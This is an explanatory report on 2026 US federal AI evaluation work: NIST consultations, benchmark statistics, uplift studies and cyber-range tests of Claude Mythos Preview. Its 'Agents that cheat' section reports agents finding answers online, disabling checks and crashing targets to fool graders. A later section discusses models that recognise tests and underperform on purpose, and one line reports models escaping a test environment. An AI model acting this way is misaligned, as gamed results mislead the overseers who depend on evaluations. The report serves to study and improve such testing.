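| NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release | March 2026 | Three workshops in 2025 and a literature review | None shown |
| NIST AI 800-5, summary of the comments | May 2026 | The comments themselves | Direct |
| NIST IR 8621, on AI incidents | After the May 2026 workshop | The workshop | None shown |
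| Draft on measuring uplift | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 | A separate round of comments | None shown |

NIST AI 800-2, the guidance on benchmark testing, also had its own consultation. A guideline may draw on the agent docket without mentioning it. Outsiders could trace such influence with more confidence if NIST published a list of the main comments on each draft and what it did about them.

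### The workshop on AI incidents

NIST also gathers input at workshops. More than 400 people took part in one on AI incident management on 14 May 2026, and NIST reported on it in NIST IR 8621.

An AI incident might be an attack on a model, the use of a model to do harm, or a malfunction. NIST's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work. One would update cybersecurity practices for responding to attacks on AI. The other would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety. The organisers scheduled talks by industry and civil society, a panel on who is responsible for what when agents are involved, and small group sessions on which existing practices work and which fail.

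Speakers also had to distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides, described information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. For example, a developer that discovers a new jailbreak might share it with competitors long before any reportable harm occurs.

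The planned work on malfunctions would help address the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had described in their comments on agents. But their comments were probably not the original reason for the work, because the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI in July 2025 to help response teams prepare for AI failures. NIST had also chosen its two lines of work before the participants met, although it asked them whether other guidance was needed.

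A workshop, unlike a docket, lets staff ask follow-up questions and hear opponents answer each other, but it leaves a weaker public record. Anyone can compare NIST's summary of the comments on AI agents with the originals, whereas someone who missed a small group session has to rely on the organisers' account of it. According to NIST, CAISI has since published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The subject overlaps with the workshop's, but that alone does not show that the participants influenced the text.

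### Do large companies dominate the record?

Companies wrote most of the prominent comments on agents. Of the roughly 70 filers that Wallsten and Oh Lam list by name, about 40 are companies, about a dozen are industry associations, and only five are university groups. The list omits the Future of Life Institute and most of the smaller submissions, so the business share of the whole docket may be lower.

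Answering well takes staff time, and experience helps. Twilio, Autodesk and PwC answered every question, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, addressed only one specific question and the section on other matters. CrowdStrike and the trade associations CTA and CTIA, which all responded to the agent request, are also on NIST's list of responses to an earlier AI request in early 2024. Individuals and small campaign groups also commented in 2024. For example, NIST's list of comments on draft guidance about secure software development includes Hugo Wong and the campaign group Control AI.

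Part of the imbalance is deliberate, because NIST particularly wanted to hear from agent developers, companies that use agents, and security researchers. Only companies can say how widely they have adopted a security practice or why they rejected it. NIST also does not count comments as votes, and one submission with good test data may be more useful than ten that repeat a position. Even so, the summary's findings of "widespread agreement" depend partly on who took part. If most of the detailed answers come from business, readers may mistake agreement among companies for general agreement.

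Wallsten and Oh Lam do not consider industry capture a major problem for now. The companies sell different things, including models, cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools, and no single firm is strong enough to dictate the result. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will write the standard, but it is less convincing on matters where companies agree. The trade associations, whose members otherwise compete, all wanted guidance to stay voluntary and flexible.

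Wallsten and Oh Lam see a greater risk in the choice of a technical design. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted companies to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Either proposal may be sound, but if NIST chose a design that one company already sells, competitors would have to adapt their products. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter Wallsten and Oh Lam found that raised the effect on competition directly. It warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small firms.

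### Is consultation too slow?

A little over four months passed between the notice requesting information on agents and the published summary, and NIST had not yet drafted guidance from the answers. CAISI had published its hijacking study a year before it asked the questions. Older guidance has moved more slowly. NIST published the second draft of its guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025, and the agent notice still cited that draft a year later. A change of government contributed to the delay, during which developers had new models to secure.

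How much the delay matters depends on what the guidance contains. Advice to block a particular jailbreak may be useless within weeks. Giving an agent only the access it needs is a practice from ordinary cybersecurity, and that advice will probably outlast many models, as will advice to repeat a test several times. Adding agent-specific advice to existing guidance, as most commenters wanted, should be faster than negotiating a new framework.

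CAISI can use what it learns before any guideline is finished. A comment that describes a new attack can inform CAISI's next evaluation, and a developer can fix a flaw in days, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The standards initiative also started before the docket closed. But acting early means acting on fewer comments, and the people who need the full 60 days to respond often have no policy department.

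Mallah suggested that NIST or its partners draft protocols quickly and let people start using them, because informal standards can be almost as useful as formal ones when time is short. That would help companies deploying agents now. It would also favour whoever has a design ready, since customers and suppliers may have built their systems around it by the time a standards body considers the alternatives.

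## February to December 2026: federal guidance on how to measure a model

While comments on AI agents were still arriving, CAISI was also writing about the more basic problem of how to measure what a model can do and how far to trust the result. NIST published five documents on measurement between January and November 2026, all voluntary.

| Document | Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | January | Automated benchmarks for language models | Draft |
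| NIST AI 800-3 | February | Statistics for benchmark scores | Technical report |
| NIST AI 800-4 | March | Monitoring AI systems after release | Report on workshops and literature |
| NIST AI 200-2 | August | Tests tailored to an organisation's own use of AI | Draft |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | November | Measuring uplift | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

### Choosing an objective and a benchmark

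In an automated benchmark evaluation, a program sends the model a fixed set of tasks, collects the answers and marks them, often with the help of another language model. The AI 800-2 draft reflects CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but also asked for comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists.

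*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that, before running any test, evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and how someone will use the result. They should then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a water plant. A capture-the-flag benchmark is easy to run, but its puzzles have planted flaws and known answers, and few involve industrial equipment. A high score would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not show that the model could help with such an attack.

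Automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks whose answers a program can check. They work less well on tasks that are subjective, that change, or that people and models do together. Testers may therefore drift towards measuring whatever is easy to mark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns about this and advises testers to compare automated marks with human judgements on a sample of answers. The network is the group of government institutes, now renamed, that first met in San Francisco in 2024. It based this guide, its first, on the NIST draft and completed it around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

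The guide also lists checks to make before adopting a benchmark. Testers should read some of the questions, find out whether models may have trained on them, and calculate whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference that matters. They should also watch for "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. The general knowledge test in CAISI's first DeepSeek report was nearly saturated, with four of the five models scoring within about a point of one another.

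### Setting up and running the test

The next step is to design a protocol, meaning all the procedures that produce the score: the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the method of marking. In its draft, NIST asks for protocols that allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and control costs. These aims can conflict, because a model that reasons for longer often scores higher and costs more, so a comparison can favour whichever model had the larger budget.

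Testers sometimes need to treat models differently to compare them fairly. According to the International Network's guide, they should mark every model's answers in the same way, but a prompt that suits one company's model may hide what another's can do. CAISI met this problem with GLM-5.2, which scored lower in mathematics without its developer's special prompt. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the search for the best prompts, tools and settings, while NIST's draft uses "performance optimisation".

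The search can also inflate the score. If testers try 50 prompts on the scored questions and keep the best one, some of the improvement is luck. They can avoid this by tuning the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another. The network also wants evaluators to document each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results, so that outsiders can judge whether the final protocol was fair.

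After that, evaluators write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. A marking program might reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". Bugs like this can matter more than any refinement of the statistics. In the 2024 tests, for example, trouble calling tools probably lowered the scores of an early version of o1.

### Reporting the result

The draft tells evaluators to give a margin of error with each score, to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and to limit their claims to what the test can support. For example, an evaluator could report that a model solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each and no internet access, but could not claim from the same data that the model can break into company networks.

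The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, as an emerging practice. Outsiders can use transcripts to find mistakes that the testers missed. But transcripts can also reveal a private benchmark's questions or a working attack method, so CAISI could hardly publish all of its own.

The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. In July, the network's guide still linked to the January draft, so other governments were drawing on the text before NIST had finished it.

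### The reliability objection

The Princeton researchers who had written to NIST about unreliable agents praised the structure of AI 800-2 in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but objected that it concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether an agent behaves consistently.

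One run of a 100-task test can give two agents the same score of about 70 per cent even though they fail in different ways. The first agent always fails the same 30 tasks, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The second has a 30 per cent chance of failing any given task on each attempt, so its owner can't tell which failures to expect.

The researchers also wanted testers to reword requests, introduce faults such as a failed connection, and compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. These additions make an accurate answer key more important. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, some official answers were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. Transcripts also showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most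 common rule violation across all the models, a problem not visible in the accuracy scores.

Whether capability or reliability matters more depends on how an agent is used. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed in all of five attempts only 17 per cent of the time, but it will succeed at least once 99.8 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and much of CAISI's work concerns attackers, but a company that lets an agent pay its bills needs it to succeed every time. The draft mentions robustness and worst-case behaviour, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. But NIST offered the guidance to companies that use AI as well as to security testers, and for those companies the Princeton criticism is sound.

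### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two agents that score 70 per cent also pose a statistical problem, which NIST took up in AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

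In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 questions, ten times each, and gets 700 correct answers out of 1,000. The estimate is 70 per cent for either quantity, but the margin of error depends on how the correct answers are spread across the questions.

If the model has an independent 70 per cent chance of answering correctly on every run of every question, the tester has 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model always gets the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has only 100 pieces of evidence about questions of this kind. The standard error of generalized accuracy is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it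 is 67 to 73 per cent in the first case and 61 to 79 per cent in the second.

Benchmark accuracy, by contrast, has no uncertainty if a model always gives the same answers to the same questions. A model that gets 70 of 100 right will score 70 per cent every time.

Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *B* be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. Let *W* be the average variance within a question, meaning how much the result changes when the model tries it again. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the standard errors are

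- √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)) for generalized accuracy;
- √(*W*/(*nk*)) for benchmark accuracy.

| Behaviour of a model that scores 70% | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every question | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Half the variance lies between questions | 3.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Same result every time on each question | 4.6 points | 0 |

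Extra runs reduce only the part that contains *W*, so a tester who wants a narrower margin for generalized accuracy will soon need more questions rather than more runs.

### The mixed model

To estimate these quantities, AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields. A simple version uses the same formula as CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models lag: the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the AI model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *δ*. The "mixed" version treats each AI model's ability as a fixed number to estimate, and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve whose width it also estimates. An analyst can then calculate generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole curve, including questions that nobody has written.

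The average can differ noticeably from performance on a typical question. If *θ* is 1 and the average difficulty is 0, the model has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is about 65 per cent.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, reasoning, and general knowledge in several languages. It gave similar scores to simpler methods, often with narrower margins of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A ranking may therefore be correct for the questions in a benchmark without showing which model is better at similar questions.

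The method also helps testers find flaws in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, chemistry questions were unusually hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard a question was for them. In the reasoning benchmark, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less when they repeated the same problem but more from one problem to another.

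These benefits depend on two extra assumptions. The first is that the difficulties roughly follow the assumed curve, which an analyst can partly check. The second is that the questions resemble a random sample of the wider set, but benchmark writers seldom choose at random and may prefer questions that are easy to mark or that last year's models got wrong. No formula can correct for questions that have little to do with the work a buyer wants done.

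### Agents that cheat

A precise score can still be wrong if the model reached the answer by a route the testers did not intend. In late 2025, CAISI searched records of its own agent evaluations for such cases. NIST calls it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers implemented it. The definition does not require the model to intend to deceive.

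CAISI found both solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the marking program without doing the task. The table gives the share of records in which an agent succeeded in either way. CAISI treats this share as a minimum because its search may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of records |
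|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Disabled checks or wrote code only to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, private version (hacking) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

One CVE-Bench task required the agent to exploit a known flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking program counted this as a success. CAISI's displayed results for this benchmark covered only 15 tasks, so a model that exploits one such loophole every time gains almost seven percentage points. On Cybench, o3 and GPT-5 were the only models that succeeded by finding answers online. They were among the more capable models in the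 sample, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, according to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. Agents also edited the tests used to grade their code, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

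CAISI found these cases by having other language models read the records and give each suspicion a confidence score from 1 to 10. Staff then checked the successful cases by hand. The reviewing models worked better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. At first, CAISI had the models flag cases too readily, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see an unflagged case.

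Cutting off internet access is the obvious remedy, but it makes tests less realistic because a real programmer or attacker would have access. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI decided to run software tests offline and to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench prompt forbade agents to use additional information, which could rule out the reasonable step of downloading the target's source code. The new prompt allows this and states that crashing the server by another method counts as failure. CAISI's AI 800-2 draft, published two months later, also identifies internet access as an important choice.

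### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. It might notice a company with an invented name and no history, a familiar puzzle, or a harmful request that is too neatly worded. If the model becomes more cautious, a safeguard evaluation will make it look safer than it is. If it deliberately does badly on a dangerous task, a capability evaluation will make it look less capable than it is. Cheating usually raises a score, but recognising a test can raise or lower it and may leave no visible error.

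A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Testers can check for a change by running the same task with and without the clues that suggest it is a test. They can also read the model's written reasoning, though this may not include everything that influenced the answer. Some precautions against cheating probably make tests easier to recognise. For example, a prompt that lists rules and warns that using a forbidden method will count as failure gives the model good evidence that it is being tested.

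Testing in realistic conditions helps, but some differences will appear only after release. Some models can detect evaluations, which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* as a reason to suspect that these models act differently in ordinary use. Their report, AI 800-4, draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and on 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six subjects: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and its wider effects on people.

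AI 800-4 mostly describes unsolved problems, such as detecting gradual changes in performance, identifying deceptive behaviour and persuading companies to share information about incidents. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, but the report does not provide any. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it was published.

### Secret questions and tests for particular uses

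NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform announced in July 2026, keeps its test data from developers to prevent models from memorising the answers in training, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. It concentrates on models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* linked the launch to wider concern about testing after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face.

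NIST's August draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations that need to put together a set of AI system tests to suit their own aims. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A hospital might combine a benchmark on medical notes with a trial in which nurses use the system, because the benchmark alone would not show whether the system saved them time. Comments closed on 6 October.

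### Measuring uplift

Benchmarks measure what a model does, but governments often want to know how much more a person can do with it. On 24 November CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, published SP 2400-801, a draft on this question. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the new federal term for AI.

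Uplift studies normally assign volunteers to the model at random, because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. If a few participants have much more experience than the rest, researchers can sort people by experience before assigning them, so that most of the experts don't end up in one group by chance.

The control group determines what the study measures. If its members have no help, the study measures the value of everything in the model, including facts that anyone could look up. The International Network's guide describes the usual comparison as the "status quo", such as an internet search. A government deciding how to respond to a new release might want the control group to use the previous model instead. This would show what the new model adds, though not the total risk. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so a control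 group given only a search engine may still be using AI unless the researchers block those answers.

The choice of participants can change the result as much. A model might help biology students a great deal because they know enough to follow its instructions, while beginners can't carry them out and specialists don't need them. Results from one group may not apply to the others. Participants also need some practice with the model, or the study will partly measure their inexperience at writing prompts. Real attackers may have a strong motive and months to prepare, and these conditions are hard to reproduce with paid volunteers over a few days.

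Several other things can distort the result:

- For safety, researchers replace the dangerous task with a harmless one, which may be easier or need different skills.
- Markers who know which participants used the model may judge their work differently.
- People who are doing badly may drop out, and more of them may do so in one group than in the other.
- A model with its normal safeguards may refuse to help, so the study measures the refusals along with the model's knowledge.
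- Researchers who measure many outcomes may report the most striking one, unless they commit to a main outcome in advance.

Even a well-designed study can be too small. Suppose 50 people have the model and 50 have only a search engine. In the first group 23 people succeed (46 per cent), and in the second 15 do (30 per cent). The measured uplift is 16 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50), or about 9.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to +35 points.

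The interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with an uplift of 35 points, which would more than double the success rate. If the true rates were 30 and 46 per cent, a study of this size would detect the difference less than 40 per cent of the time. Because the interval includes zero, a summary might describe the result as "no significant uplift", which an official could easily take to mean that the model is harmless.

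To detect it 80 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. They could use fewer if they scored each step of the task instead of recording only success or failure, provided the steps matter for the final result. Otherwise they have to recruit about 280 people with the right background for what may be several days of laboratory work, and the developer may release a newer model before they finish.

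## April to June 2026: hacking tests and the order on covered frontier models

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

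Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

To attack a system, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview improved most at developing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for a flaw overnight and had a complete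 exploit by morning.

The model's ability to do this came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training by Anthropic. Other developers could therefore expect the same result from building a better programming assistant, even if they did not want it.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired in April and publishing the details would have helped attackers. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

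The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But they were spending much more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

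### Why Mythos changed US policy

The Trump administration had treated safety rules for American developers mainly as an obstacle in the race with China. Mythos Preview, an American model, became a security concern in its own right because federal agencies run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw a national security emergency.

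The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, was testing the model by May, as Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over how the military could use its models. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government was thus influencing who could use the model before it had written a procedure for doing so.

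David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's chief AI adviser in March, expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American systems rather than constrain American companies. His forecast held up fairly well. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's skill at hacking. But the forecast also supports early testing, because defenders need to know what a model can do before anyone can download it.

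### How testers score single exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before deployment and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, the format it had used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. It had since added two harder levels, "practitioner" and "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

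This score is an average over five attempts per challenge, so it understates what an attacker who can keep trying would achieve. It is not comparable with the institute's 2024 scores, because the institute then counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. The UK AI Security Institute therefore estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80 per cent reliability, meaning that the model would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks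 and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The institute then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute left out any single model. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

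Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat these trends, but the test could not measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. A longer test needs new tasks, and each one may take an expert days to build and to time.

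### Attacking a simulated company network

Single exercises test one skill at a time. A real intruder has to get from one machine to the next, often through dozens of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in order, with the same independent chance of success at each. At 90 per cent per step, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time, at 96 per cent about 27 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 72 per cent. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so this is only a rough guide.

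UK AISI tests such attacks on a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model can safely attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The British and American institutes later used it to test Kimi K3. UK AISI gave each leading model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first to take over the whole network. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

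A second range, Cooling Tower, represents an organisation that runs industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not get past the office computers, so the test showed little about how it would handle the machinery. The institute later received a newer version and repeated both tests.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 |
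| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to finish, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and about 26 to 88 per cent for six. These intervals overlap so much that the results on The Last Ones alone cannot establish that the newer version is better. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower and did much better on other benchmarks.

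According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given its partners the newer version on 7 April. The first government results published on Mythos Preview therefore came from a weaker version than the one already in use. UK AISI and its American counterpart had faced a similar problem in 2024, when they received a faulty early version of o1. A pre-deployment evaluation covers one version of a model that the developer may still be improving.

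### What an undefended network leaves out

The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulated networks it used for testing had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

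*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic study, tested more of the attack by requiring models to find their own way into the network from outside. Frontier models completed a significant share of the tasks, but they missed less obvious ways in, and their results varied when they repeated the same task. They also touched honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to reveal intruders, and left other warning signs, so alert security staff would have had a chance to stop them.

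*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a paper by the American research organisation RAND, likewise recommends adding active defenders to hacking tests. RAND also saw one model exploit the progress that another had made in the same system, which saved time and money. A test that starts each model on a clean network would miss this danger.

Other limits of the British tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. UK AISI planned new ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks, partly because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

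### The agreements of 5 May

Meanwhile, CAISI was gaining access to more American models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and confirmed that it had renegotiated its existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had first signed in 2024, and xAI had reportedly made an unannounced agreement under Biden. The announcement did not mention Meta.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover joint research and evaluations of models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

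The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Testers there could, for example, give a model a task based on a real weakness in a military network, which they could not safely do on a company's computers. CAISI's official mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably lead the classified ones.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Görgen described them all as tests before deployment, but NIST's wording also covers assessments after release. CAISI had published only a few reports, so the public could not tell how many of the evaluations had found a serious problem or led a developer to change anything.

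Within a week of announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department had removed its page about them, and the link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall. Axios noted that his predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

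Industry's first reactions were favourable. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for such work. He praised its voluntary approach and wanted the federal government to lead the evaluation of frontier models. Software companies had an interest in that outcome because one voluntary federal tester is easier to deal with than separate state requirements. On the same day, UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

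### Testing without sharing secrets

In a classified test, a developer may not want to hand over its weights, and an intelligence agency may not want the developer to see its questions. CAISI had started research on this problem on 27 March, when it signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing across organisations. They planned to develop ways to run rigorous tests while keeping the data, model or benchmark confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

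The agency and the developer could each place their secret material in a sealed computing system, approve the program that runs the test, and receive only the score. Neither could copy the other's material. But CAISI's own records had shown that agents sometimes cheat and that marking programs sometimes make mistakes, and a score alone would hide both problems. Testers would also need to read what the model did, so the two sides would have to agree on how much more to release.

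NIST expected the research, which was not mainly about hacking, to help measure AI's effects on productivity and the workforce. In that work, the secret information is more likely to be a company's records than details of a weapon.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, four weeks after CAISI's announcement. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. For example, it gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. Mythos Preview had shown why this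 was needed, because a model that finds thousands of flaws at once can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced hacking abilities. The process covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but poor hacking skills would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

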